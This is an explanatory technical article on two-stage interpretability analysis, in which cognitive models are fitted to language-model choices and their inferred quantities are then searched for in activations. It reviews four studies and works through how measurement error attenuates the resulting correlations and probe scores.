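# Two-stage estimation errors in interpretability: fitting a model to behaviour, then searching activations for what it infers

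## What is a two-stage analysis of behaviour and activations?

A two-stage analysis is a method for inferring what a neural network computes when it makes choices. In the first stage, a researcher fits a cognitive model to a record of those choices. A cognitive model is a small mathematical model of how an agent turns experience into choices. The fitted model implies values for unobserved quantities, such as how much reward the network expected before each choice. In the second stage, the researcher searches the network's activations, the internal values it computes, for signals that match these quantities. If a signal rises and falls with the model's estimate of expected reward, the researcher concludes, more or less cautiously, that the network represents expected reward.

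Neuroscientists used two-stage analysis on brain scans long before anyone tried it on language models. *Computational parametric mapping of functional neuroimaging data* (Steinkamp, Chaker and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common strategy that is over two decades old. The method is newer in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Interest there comes from what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the interpretability gap, the difference between what these models do and what people understand about how they do it.

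### What a researcher can read inside a network

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers, and every layer outputs a list of numbers for every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) searched for prediction errors in Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers with 8,192 numbers each, or about 655,000 numbers per token. Researchers can read all of these numbers exactly, which no brain scanner allows. But the numbers carry no labels, and the network may spread one concept over many of them. Two tools help researchers interpret them.

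A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name to work by Alain and Bengio in 2017, who trained simple classifiers on the layers of a network to see how well each layer's numbers revealed the information a task required. For a continuous quantity the probe is ordinary least squares, the form that *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses for the positions of objects. Write a(t) for the list of activations on occasion t and y(t) for the quantity. The probe is then the list of weights w that minimises

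Σ [y(t) − w·a(t)]²

with the sum running over all occasions. A good fit on fresh data means that a weighted sum of activations recovers the quantity. A bad fit is harder to read, because the network may hold the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

The probe needs a target y(t). In a two-stage analysis, the target comes from the cognitive model and is a quantity such as expected reward, which can't be checked the way an object's position can.

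The second tool, the sparse autoencoder, trains without a target. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of the network being studied from a few active units at a time, and each of its units is called a sparse autoencoder feature. Training penalises both the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations and the total activity of the units, which pushes most units to zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing, unlike a raw activation. After training, the researcher compares the features with the inferred quantity, usually by correlating each feature with it and keeping the best match. This selects from existing features rather than fitting a new direction to the target, as a probe does.

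The idea comes from decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues note. It is hard to say in general how well it works on language models. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) and found that differences in design assumptions, evaluation aims and experimental settings make it harder to reach an overall verdict.

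### An agent with two options

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B, and receives a reward of 1 or 0 after each choice. The agent could be a person at a pair of slot machines or a language model that reads the outcomes as text. Wilson and Collins (2019) use the slot-machine version as their teaching example in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, with one machine that pays out 20% of the time and another 80%.

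A standard cognitive model for this task consists of a rule for learning and a rule for choosing. Let V(t) be the reward the agent expects from an option on trial t, and r(t) the reward it then receives. The difference between them is the prediction error:

δ(t) = r(t) − V(t)

The agent moves its expectation by a fraction of that error:

V(t+1) = V(t) + αδ(t)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the agent never learns, and if α is 1, it expects whatever happened last time. Each option has its own value, and in the simplest version only the chosen option's value changes.

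The rule for choosing, known as softmax, converts the two values into probabilities:

P(A) = exp(βV_A) / [exp(βV_A) + exp(βV_B)]

Here β is the sensitivity of choice to value. When β = 0, the agent picks either option with probability 1/2, whatever their values. As β grows, it picks the higher-valued option more often. These choice probabilities are the agent's policy.

Suppose the agent picks A four times in a row and receives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1, and that both values start at zero. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the first prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1, so A's value rises to 0.1. The second is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which raises the value to 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. The table shows this calculation for all four rewards at two learning rates.

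| Trial | Reward | V(t), α = 0.1 | δ(t), α = 0.1 | V(t), α = 0.5 | δ(t), α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.19 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.171 | 0.829 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| After trial 4 | | 0.254 | | 0.688 | |

On trial 3 no reward comes. The slow learner expected only 0.19, so its expectation hardly changes. The fast learner expected 0.75, and its expectation falls by half. The observable choices and rewards are identical in the two cases, but the hidden series differ in size and somewhat in shape. Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, ran the same kind of comparison in simulation with learning rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both the values and the prediction errors varied more widely at higher learning rates.

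Anyone who wants to look for V(t) inside the agent therefore has to settle on a learning rate first.

### Stage one: from choices to parameters

The usual way to choose α and β is maximum likelihood. The researcher takes a candidate pair, runs the model through the recorded trials, and notes the probability it gives to each choice the agent really made. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record under that pair, and the estimate is the pair with the largest likelihood. In practice software adds logarithms instead,

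LL(α, β) = Σ log P(choice on trial t, given all earlier choices and rewards)

because a product of hundreds of numbers below one soon becomes too small for a computer to store.

In the four trials above, B keeps the value zero because the agent never tries it. With β = 3 and α = 0.5, the model gives the four choices of A the probabilities 0.50, 0.82, 0.90 and 0.75, and their product is 0.28. With β = 3 and α = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.57, 0.64 and 0.63, and the product is 0.11. The fast learner therefore fits better when both have β = 3. But if β can vary too, a slow learner with α = 0.1 and β = 12 reaches 0.31 and fits better than the fast learner with β = 3, because a strong response to small differences in value produces much the same choices as a weak response to large ones. And since this agent never chose B, the likelihood keeps rising with β towards a ceiling of 0.5, so no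 finite estimate of β is best.

Four trials are far too few for a reliable fit. To find out how many are enough, researchers simulate agents with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices and compare the estimates with the true values. This check is called parameter recovery. Wilson and Collins repeated it 1,000 times, with 1,000 trials in each simulation. The estimates matched the true values fairly well when β was between 1 and 10, but outside that range the estimates of both β and α were worse. Wilson and Collins call even a successful recovery a best-case scenario, because the fitted model is the same one that generated the choices, which can't be guaranteed with a real agent.

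Researchers can also skip the estimation and set the learning rate in advance. Some brain-imaging studies had to do this because their subjects received rewards passively and made no choices that a model could be fitted to. Demircan and colleagues list learning rates of 0.1 and 0.05, depending on the task, among their model's settings.

### Stage two: from parameters to activations

After estimating α and β, the researcher runs the model through the experiment again and records V(t) and δ(t) on every trial. Wilson and Collins recommend giving the model the agent's own choices. If the model generated its own choices, it would soon pick B where the agent had picked A, and from then on it would learn from rewards the agent never received.

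The output is a column of numbers, one per trial. Beside it the researcher sets the activations from the same trials, recorded at a fixed point in the text such as the token just before the network names its choice. What remains is a regression. In brain imaging the inferred quantity is the regressor, the variable that does the explaining, and the brain signal s(t) is what it explains:

s(t) = b·V(t) + noise

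A slope b reliably different from zero counts as evidence that the region tracks V. A linear probe reverses the regression and predicts V(t) from the activations. With sparse autoencoder features, the comparison is often a plain correlation, which treats the two variables the same way. These differences matter because an error in V(t) affects a regression differently when V(t) is the predictor than when it is the outcome.

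### Series, scores and parameters

Value and prediction error change from trial to trial. A run of 300 choices therefore yields 300 values to compare with 300 sets of activations, but neighbouring values are similar because each is the previous value plus a correction.

A utility, unlike a learned value, belongs to an item. Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a network which of two outcomes it prefers, over many pairs of outcomes. The same softmax rule applies, with a fixed utility u for each outcome replacing the learned value. If the network picks X over Y 73 times out of 100, then with β set to 1 the fitted difference in utility is ln(73/27), or about 1. Only differences in utility are meaningful, because adding 5 to every utility leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Doubling every utility while halving β also leaves them unchanged, so the zero point and the unit are both conventions.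 In the second stage, each item is one data point, however many comparisons went into estimating its utility.

Researchers may also want to study the learning rate itself. Each agent has only one fitted learning rate, so relating it to anything internal takes several agents. Twenty agents give twenty data points, even if each made a thousand choices. Psychologists correlate fitted parameters with people's ages or symptom scores, or compare them between patients and healthy volunteers. For networks, the agents might be several models, or one model at several points in its training.

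Many of the possible errors depend on which of these a study uses. An error in α systematically distorts a whole series of values, while an item that appears in few comparisons mainly gets a noisy score.

### Where the method comes from

Two papers in the April 2003 issue of *Neuron* are early examples. In *Temporal difference models and reward-related learning in the human brain* (2003), people in a scanner learned that a signal predicted a pleasant taste. Under the study's learning model, the prediction error first occurs at the taste, which is unexpected. After learning, it occurs at the signal instead, because the signal is still unexpected but the taste that follows is not. The researchers computed this error and regressed the scans on it. They found a significant correlation in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies behind the eyes.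 *Temporal Prediction Errors in a Passive Learning Task Activate Human Striatum*, by McClure, Berns and Montague (2003), also linked the human striatum to prediction errors. Recordings from monkeys had already suggested that dopamine cells in the midbrain carry such errors, and a commentary in the same issue, *Principles of pleasure prediction* (2003), described the two studies as among the strongest evidence to date that the same account holds for people.

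Researchers were drawn to the method because it might explain what a signal means. An ordinary scanning study compares brain activity under two conditions. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, wrote that such a study can usually show that an area is involved in a task, but not its precise role. O'Doherty, Hampton and Kim (2007), in *Model-based fMRI and its application to reward learning and decision making*, likewise thought the method's key advantage was that it could give insight into how an area carries out a process, while older techniques showed only where the process happens.

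That promise is if anything more tempting for artificial networks, where researchers can easily locate activity but don't know what it means. A label such as "prediction error" also has a definite meaning here, because it specifies a particular number for every trial, and researchers can find that the activations don't follow those numbers.

Between the choices and that label, error can enter in several places:

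- The record of choices is finite and partly random, so the estimates of α and β miss their true values, and a mistake in one can hide a mistake in the other.
- A researcher may fix a parameter by assumption, or apply one value to agents that differ.
- The cognitive model may lack something the agent does. Katahira and Toyama give the example of forgetting, in which the values of options decay over time. A model without forgetting is then wrong at every setting of its parameters.
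- The second stage treats the computed series as if somebody had measured it, and random error in a regressor shrinks the slope towards zero.
- A search over dozens of layers and thousands of features will turn up some matches by chance, and more of them if the series drifts slowly.
- Reward, value and prediction error are built from one another, so a signal that follows one of them will often correlate with the rest.

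## Which studies of language models work this way, and what did they find?

Four studies from October 2024 to May 2026 apply two-stage analysis, or something close to it, to language models. They differ in how much of the first stage they estimate from choices, and therefore in which errors can reach the second stage. The researchers set almost every parameter by hand in one study and estimated thousands of utilities from choices alone in another.

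### Prediction errors in a two-step game

Demircan and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play a simple text game. In each episode, Llama first picks Left or Right, which takes it to a state called Apple or Orange and earns nothing. It then picks Left or Right again and receives points. The same actions always lead to the same results, and the prompt lists all earlier episodes, so Llama can learn the game without any change to its weights. The researchers ran the game 100 times, with 30 episodes in each run. A random policy picked the actions in the first seven episodes of each run so that Llama would see enough of the game to learn it.

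Since the first choice never earns anything, a learner that counts only immediate rewards has no reason to prefer Left or Right there. Demircan and colleagues therefore used Q-learning, which keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Its prediction error, called the temporal difference error, looks one step ahead:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the best action in the Apple state has a value of 6, and going Left at the start has a value of 2. With γ = 0.99, going Left produces an error of 0 + 5.94 − 2 = 3.94, although no points have arrived yet. The value of Left increases by αδ, as in the simpler model.

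The researchers compared three models of Llama's choices by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729, and a reward-only model, which is Q-learning with γ set to 0, scored 2,864. A repetition model, which predicts each choice from how often Llama had picked that action in that state before, scored 5,745. The smaller 8-billion-parameter Llama performed at roughly chance level, so the researchers left it out of the rest of the analysis.

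Demircan and colleagues describe these models as fitted, but fitting to the choices determined very little in them. The researchers set the learning rate to 0.1 and the discount to 0.99, and they averaged the errors over the last four transitions because this gave a good match to both behaviour and activations. The only remaining parameter is the softmax sensitivity β, for which they give no value. Once the actions and points are known, the prediction error δ at each step is the same whether β is 0.5 or 5. So sampling error in a fitted parameter can't have distorted the series that the researchers looked for inside Llama, though a badly chosen learning rate or discount could have.

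For the search, they recorded the activations at the word "pick", just before Llama names an action, and trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer. The training data came from the original game and from two variants in which either the rewards or the transitions changed partway through, because such changes produce large prediction errors. Each autoencoder had 16,384 units, of which at most a few dozen varied. The unit that best matched the prediction error was in layer 34, with a correlation of r = 0.58, so the two share about a third of their variance (r² = 0.34). In the runs that the researchers plot, this unit's activation jumps after a surprising reward or transition, much as the temporal difference error does. They also found units that correlated with the Q-values.

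### How much of Llama's behaviour does Q-learning explain?

A score of 2,729 means little without a chance score to compare it with. A model that gives each of the two actions a probability of 1/2 adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to its score for every choice. The 100 runs contain 100 × 30 × 2 = 6,000 choices, and the random policy made 1,400 of them. Demircan and colleagues don't specify whether their scores include these 1,400 choices. The chance score is about 3,188 (4,600 × 0.693) if they are excluded and about 4,159 (6,000 × 0.693) if they are included.

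Dividing a score by the number of choices, reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives the average (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the actions taken.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability, 4,600 choices | Typical probability, 6,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Reward-only | 2,864 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Chance | 3,188 or 4,159 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
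| Repetition | 5,745 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

On the smaller count, Q-learning gives Llama's choices a typical probability of 0.55, only a little better than a coin flip. On the larger count it fits better, and the table understates how much, because 1,400 of the 6,000 choices were coin flips that no model could have predicted. Those flips add about 970 on average to any model's negative log-likelihood. The remaining 1,759, spread over Llama's own 4,600 choices, would correspond to a typical probability of about 0.68. On either count, a good deal of the behaviour remains unexplained.

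The researchers drew Llama's actions at random from its output probabilities, so even a perfect cognitive model would have missed many of them and could have received a middling score. With a language model, unlike a person, these probabilities can be read directly, and scoring the choices with them gives the best result that could be expected of any cognitive model. Demircan and colleagues don't report that number, so nobody can tell how much of the 2,729 comes from Llama's randomness and how much from misspecification.

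The gap of 135 between Q-learning and the reward-only model probably comes from only half of the choices, the first in each episode. At the second choice there is no later state to look ahead to, so both models compute the same error, r − Q. At the first choice, the reward-only model learns nothing, so its probability stays at 1/2. As an approximation, if both models start with values of zero and use the same β, and we ignore the averaging over transitions, the whole gap comes from the 2,300 first choices outside the random episodes. The comparison's only behavioural evidence for looking ahead, rather than simply tracking rewards, is then a gain of about 0.059 per first choice, which raises the typical probability from 0.50 to 0.53.

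The gain is statistically reliable. For the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, the researchers added a paired t-test over the 100 runs, which gave t(99) = −3.40. But with 100 runs, that result means the average difference is only about a third of the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences are roughly normal, the reward-only model fitted better in more than a third of the runs.

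The repetition model's score of 5,745 is worse than chance, which suggests that its β was not free to fall to 0. A softmax model with β = 0 predicts exactly at chance, so one with a free β can do at least that well on the data it is fitted to. If β was restricted, the comparison rules out only one particular strength of repetition. Demircan and colleagues propose adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model in future work. A reviewer suggested a fairer alternative, a look-up model that favours whatever action Llama took in the same state during its highest-scoring episode so far, with a fitted temperature (the inverse of β). Q-learning predicted the choices better than this model too.

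The published version also repeats most of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Neither played the two-step game as well as Llama, and the reinforcement-learning models predicted their choices less accurately, but the correlations between features and prediction errors stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the correlations aren't peculiar to Llama. But correlations that hold up when the fit gets worse are a problem for the usual reading of a two-stage analysis, which takes the inferred quantity seriously because the model fits behaviour well.

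Two other tasks in the same paper, a grid world and a graph without rewards, gave similar or larger correlations. In the grid world, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning program instead of making its own, so the researchers knew the program's true values without having to infer them.

### Exploration in an alchemy game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used a much less tidy task, the video game Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones. The game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, of which only 3,452 produce anything. Over 500 trials, human players discovered 42 elements on average, Llama 3.1 70B 25, GPT-4o 35, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 177.

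The researchers wanted to know what guides the choice of elements, and considered two possibilities. The first is uncertainty, meaning a preference for elements that the player has seldom tried. They compute it for each element e as

U(e) = √[ln T / (t(e) + 1)]

where T is the number of trials and t(e) is the number of times the player has chosen e. After 100 trials, an element that the player has never used has an uncertainty of 2.15, and one that it has used nine times has 0.68. The formula contains no free parameter.

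The second is empowerment, which is how useful an element is for making others. In this game "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. Pan and colleagues took their starting values from a neural network that Brändle and colleagues had used in an earlier study of human players. The network estimates the chance that a combination will work, what the result would be, and how useful that result would be in turn. During the game, the researchers raise an element's empowerment by one factor when a combination creates something new and lower it by another when it fails.

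Uncertainty and empowerment therefore both have values before anyone fits a regression to a language model's choices. The choices determine only the regression's weights. The regression predicts whether the language model chose each element, using the trial number and the element's uncertainty and empowerment. Most language models had an empowerment weight near zero, far below that of human players, but o1's was higher than the human weight. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the output more random, increased the uncertainty weight but had no clear effect on the empowerment weight.

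This is a looser case of two-stage analysis, because the researchers didn't use the fitted weights to compute the series they then looked for. Errors in those weights therefore can't affect the second stage, but errors in the formula or the outside network can, and more data from the language model wouldn't remove them.

For the second stage, Pan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of Llama 3.1 70B, using the activations for the elements available on each trial, and correlated every unit with uncertainty and empowerment. The strongest correlation with uncertainty was in layer 2 (r = 0.73), and the strongest with empowerment was in layer 72 (r = 0.55). When they predicted choices from single units, the largest weight was in layer 1. They concluded that the model settles on a choice before it has processed empowerment, which is why the title describes language models as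 thinking too fast. The correlations come from the January 2025 preprint, and the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS later that year also describes early uncertainty and late empowerment. They found a similar pattern in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They couldn't run the search on o1, the model with the strongest empowerment weight, because OpenAI doesn't release its internals.

The order of the layers is weaker evidence than it looks. Uncertainty here is a transformed count of how often an element has come up before. If a model tends to choose rarely used elements, any unit that correlates with this count will help predict its choices, whether or not the choice has been determined by that layer. The information may also be available in layers before the one where the correlation is highest.

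The two stages also give different results for empowerment. It had almost no weight in the model fitted to Llama's choices, yet a unit in layer 72 correlates with it at 0.55. Pan and colleagues conclude that Llama represents empowerment but doesn't use it when choosing. They may well be right, but then the behaviour doesn't support the match between the unit and empowerment, and the only evidence for it is the correlation and a test in which they switched the unit off.

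### Utilities for 500 outcomes

A different kind of study infers one score per item. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, which included receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out, and recorded how often the model preferred each outcome.

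To turn these frequencies into utilities they used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random quantity that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It works much like the softmax rule, except that each outcome also has its own degree of noise. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model prefers the better outcome 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so only 69% of the time.

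Mazeika and colleagues estimated 500 means and 500 variances from the choices, fixing only the shape of the distribution and the independence of the utilities, so the amount of data per outcome matters. Asking about all 124,750 possible pairs would take a lot of compute, so they began with a random set in which every outcome appeared equally often. After each fit, they added pairs whose estimated means were close together and whose outcomes had few comparisons so far. This spreads out the questions, so few outcomes should end up with very noisy scores, but it also makes later questions depend on earlier estimates.

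Larger models had more orderly preferences. The probability of a cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, was below 1% in the largest models, and the fitted utilities predicted held-out preferences more accurately as models grew. The utilities predicted free-form answers less well. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in somewhat more than 60% of cases.

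In the second stage, Mazeika and colleagues used the same preference data to train linear probes that predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the network's activations on the outcome's text. They scored each probe by how many of the network's pairwise preferences its predictions reproduced. Accuracy was higher in later layers and in larger networks, and in the larger networks it approached the accuracy of the directly fitted utilities. They took this as evidence that the hidden states contain representations of utility.

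### Testing a probe on a separate measurement

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, measured utilities in the same way but were stricter about the second stage. Their items are tasks, and the language model chooses which of two to complete, so its choice has a small consequence. They used 6,000 tasks from five sources, including real chat logs, mathematics problems and harmful requests, and studied Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

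As before, the researchers estimate a utility u for each task by maximum likelihood. They then record the activations at the token that ends the user's message and fit a probe by ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with an added penalty, λ|w|², on large weights. A probe has thousands of weights, and without the penalty it could reproduce the utilities of its training tasks almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. The researchers used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to choose the penalty λ, and 1,000 to test the result. (An appendix gives the held-out pool as 4,000 tasks, which is hard to square with this split.)

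On held-out tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at r ≈ 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, so it explained about 75% and 89% of the variance. The researchers also sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87, so most of the probe's success can't come from learning which topics have high utilities. The probe outperformed a baseline that predicts utilities from a separate text encoder, both on held-out tasks and on held-out topics.

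The training and test utilities come from separate measurement runs with separate tasks, because utilities from a single run aren't independent. If the network happens to pick task X over task Y a few times more often than it usually would, a joint fit overestimates X's utility and underestimates Y's. If X is in the training set and Y in the test set, the same chance error affects both. With separate runs, no comparison contributes to both sets. The probe may still learn some of the noise in its training utilities, but that noise can't improve its test score.

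A second run doesn't remove errors that affect both runs in the same way. If the wording of the question or the form of the utility model distorts the scores, for example, the probe's measured accuracy will include its success at predicting the distortion. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the choice of tasks affected their results by removing each of the five task sources in turn and repeating the analysis on Gemma. The utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.99 with the originals. The probe's direction depended considerably more on which tasks were included. Its cosine with the original direction ranged from 0.96 down to 0.71, which is an angle of about 45 degrees. Gilg and colleagues do not claim that the direction is unique, and report that several probes at right angles to one another can track preferences.

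They also checked whether the probe's score tracks the network's preferences when those preferences change. After instructions such as "you adore cheese", the change in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in behaviour on the tasks concerned. In a harder test, they gave Gemma an evil persona, whose utilities correlated at −0.15 with those of the default assistant. The probe trained on the assistant still predicted the persona's utilities at r = 0.24. Simply copying the assistant's preferences would have given a negative correlation, but 0.24 is only about 6% of the variance. For a version of Qwen that the researchers had fine-tuned into a sadistic character, transfer in either direction was essentially zero.

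### Running the inference backwards

Activations can also be used to improve the cognitive model. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped sparse autoencoder features that respond to similar tasks into 270 clusters ("parcels"). They looked at which internal signatures appeared when language models simulated human decisions, and used these to guide changes to classical models of human decision-making. The refined models predicted held-out behaviour better.

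This is a reasonable way to find out what a cognitive model lacks, and the held-out behaviour provides an independent test. Searching the same activations for the refined model's variables would be a problem, however. Some agreement would be certain, because those activations had helped to shape the model.

### Comparing the results

The results of these studies are not directly comparable. Demircan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.58 between a series that changes from step to step and a single feature, which they picked because it matched best. Gilg and colleagues used a weighted sum of thousands of activations, with weights chosen to predict the target, and found a correlation of 0.94 on tasks the probe had never seen. Mazeika and colleagues report accuracy on pairwise preferences, which is on a different scale. Three of the four groups (all except Mazeika and colleagues) also altered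 the activations they had found and observed what the network did, which can support causal claims that a correlation alone cannot.

| Study | Networks searched | Estimated from choices | Set by hand or taken from elsewhere | Target and tool | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demircan and colleagues | Llama 3 70B; later Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B | At most the choice sensitivity β | Learning rate 0.1, discount 0.99, averaging window | Prediction error at each step; autoencoder features | r = 0.58 in block 34 (Llama, two-step game) |
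| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B and 8B | Weights on uncertainty and empowerment | Uncertainty formula; empowerment from an outside network | Both quantities for each element; autoencoder features | r = 0.73 in layer 2 (uncertainty), r = 0.55 in layer 72 (empowerment), both for 70B |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Open-source models of several sizes | Mean and variance of utility for 500 outcomes | Normal distribution of utilities | Utility of each outcome; linear probe | Accuracy close to that of the fitted utilities in larger models |
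| Gilg and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B | Utilities for a pool of 6,000 tasks | Form of the utility model | Utility of each task; linear probe | r ≈ 0.87 (Gemma) and r ≈ 0.94 (Qwen) on held-out tasks |

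## What happens when estimated quantities are treated as if they were observed?

A network that picks outcome X over outcome Y 73 times out of 100 has a fitted utility difference of about 1. Another 100 questions could easily give a count of 68 or 78, and so a fitted difference of 0.75 or 1.27. The second stage of a two-stage analysis uses whichever estimate the first stage produced as if it had been observed. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error in the estimate and where the estimate enters the regression, and in some cases it does none.

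### How random error weakens a relation

Let x be the true quantity, such as the utility of an outcome, and x* the researcher's estimate of it:

x* = x + u

The simplest assumption about the error u is that it averages zero and is unrelated to x and to everything else in the analysis. Statisticians call this classical error. The two variances then add up, and the reliability of the estimate is the share that comes from x:

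λ = var(x) / [var(x) + var(u)]

Suppose an activation s follows the true quantity with slope b, so that s = bx + noise. In a large sample, regressing s on x* gives the slope cov(x*, s)/var(x*). Since u is unrelated to s, the covariance is still b·var(x), the same as without error. But the denominator has grown from var(x) to var(x) + var(u), so the slope becomes

b* = b·var(x) / [var(x) + var(u)] = λb

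A correlation divides by the standard deviation of x* instead of its variance, so it shrinks by the square root:

r* = √λ · r

This shrinking is called attenuation. With a reliability of 0.5, the slope halves and the correlation loses 29% of its size.

Reliability depends heavily on how many choices are used for each estimate. If a network prefers X to Y with probability p, the fitted difference from n comparisons has a standard error of about 1/√[np(1−p)]. For p = 0.73, the standard error is 0.23 with 100 comparisons and 0.71 with ten. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 1 and the standard error is about the same for every pair, the reliability is 0.95 with 100 comparisons and 0.66 with ten.

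Researchers can also measure reliability by collecting the choices twice and fitting each set separately. The two estimates share x but not their errors, so the correlation between them is λ. An error that repeats in both sets counts as part of x. Alternatively, researchers can subtract a known error variance from the observed variance and divide the result by the observed variance. Matzke (2014), in *Bayesian explorations in mathematical psychology*, gives a made-up example in which average response times have an observed variance of 1,732 and an error variance of 606, so the reliability is 0.65.

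When both variables are estimates, the correlation between them is r* = r·√(λ₁λ₂), where r is the true correlation and λ₁ and λ₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of estimates. Matzke, Ly and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlations in the Presence of Measurement Error*, illustrate this with 80 imaginary pairs of identical twins, each of whom completes 100 trials of a letter task. They fitted a model of response times to each twin's data and correlated one of its parameters between the twins. The true correlation was 0.86, but the correlation between the estimates was 0.75. If the shortfall is all attenuation and the two sets are equally reliable, their reliability is about 0.87, which most psychologists would consider good. Of 28 articles that reported correlations in the 2012 volume of a leading psychology journal, Matzke and colleagues found only one that corrected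 for measurement error.

Attenuation also makes a real relation easier to miss. At the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 85 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, but about 172 if reliability is 0.5.

### Why the direction of the regression matters

A linear probe uses the inferred quantity as the target of the regression instead of a predictor. The predictors are the activations, which the researcher knows exactly, so the error is in the target y* = y + u, where y is the true quantity and u is the error. For a single activation a, the slope is cov(a, y + u)/var(a). Since u is unrelated to a, this equals cov(a, y)/var(a), the slope for the true quantity. The same holds for every weight in a probe with many activations, so random error in the target does not bias the weights.

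It does limit how well the probe can score. No activation can predict u, so

R²(y*) = λ · R²(y)

and even a probe that recovered the true quantity perfectly would explain only a share λ of the variance in the estimates.

On held-out tasks, the probes of Gilg and colleagues explained about 75% of the variance in Gemma's utilities and 89% in Qwen's. Because reliability limits how much variance a probe can explain, the reliabilities must be at least that high if the errors in the test utilities are random. The correlation between probe and true utility then lies between 0.87 and 1 for Gemma and between 0.94 and 1 for Qwen, so attenuation can't have lowered either measured correlation by much.

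Unbiased weights can still be inaccurate. Estimating p weights from n training items by ordinary least squares adds roughly p/n times the residual variance to the mean squared error on new data, as long as p is well below n. Noise in the targets is part of that residual variance, so a probe with unreliable targets needs more training items to do equally well. A penalty on large weights, such as the one Gilg and colleagues used, shrinks the weights even if the targets contain no error.

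### Comparing networks and comparing layers

Suppose two networks encode value equally well, with a true correlation of 0.8 between value and the best feature in each. The researcher's estimates of value have a reliability of 0.9 for the first network and 0.5 for the second. The observed correlations are then 0.8 × √0.9 = 0.76 and 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.57. The best feature therefore explains 58% of the variance in estimated value in the first network and 32% in the second, and the researcher would probably report that the first network represents value much more accurately.

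A network that chooses more consistently gives more reliable utility estimates from the same number of questions, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more orderly preferences. Probe accuracy could therefore rise with size, as it did in their study, even if every network represented utility equally well. They scored the probes on the network's pairwise preferences, but inconsistent choices limit that score too. The accuracy of the fitted utilities on the same preferences is a rough ceiling for the probe's accuracy. How far the probe falls below this ceiling is a fairer basis for comparing networks than its accuracy alone.

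The gap between the correlations of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen could also come from error in the estimated utilities. If the reliability of the utilities were 0.80 for Gemma and 0.93 for Qwen, the correlation with the true utilities would be 0.97 in both. Measuring the same tasks twice in each network would show whether a difference in reliability explains the gap.

Ranking layers within one network is safer, because every layer is compared with the same estimates and every correlation shrinks by the same factor. At a reliability of 0.5, three layers with true correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 would show 0.57, 0.42 and 0.28. The order is unchanged, but the gaps are smaller, so chance can more easily reverse two layers that are next to each other in the ranking. This holds only if the error is unrelated to every layer. If the fitted model overestimates the utility of outcomes with long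 descriptions, a layer that encodes length will move up the ranking.

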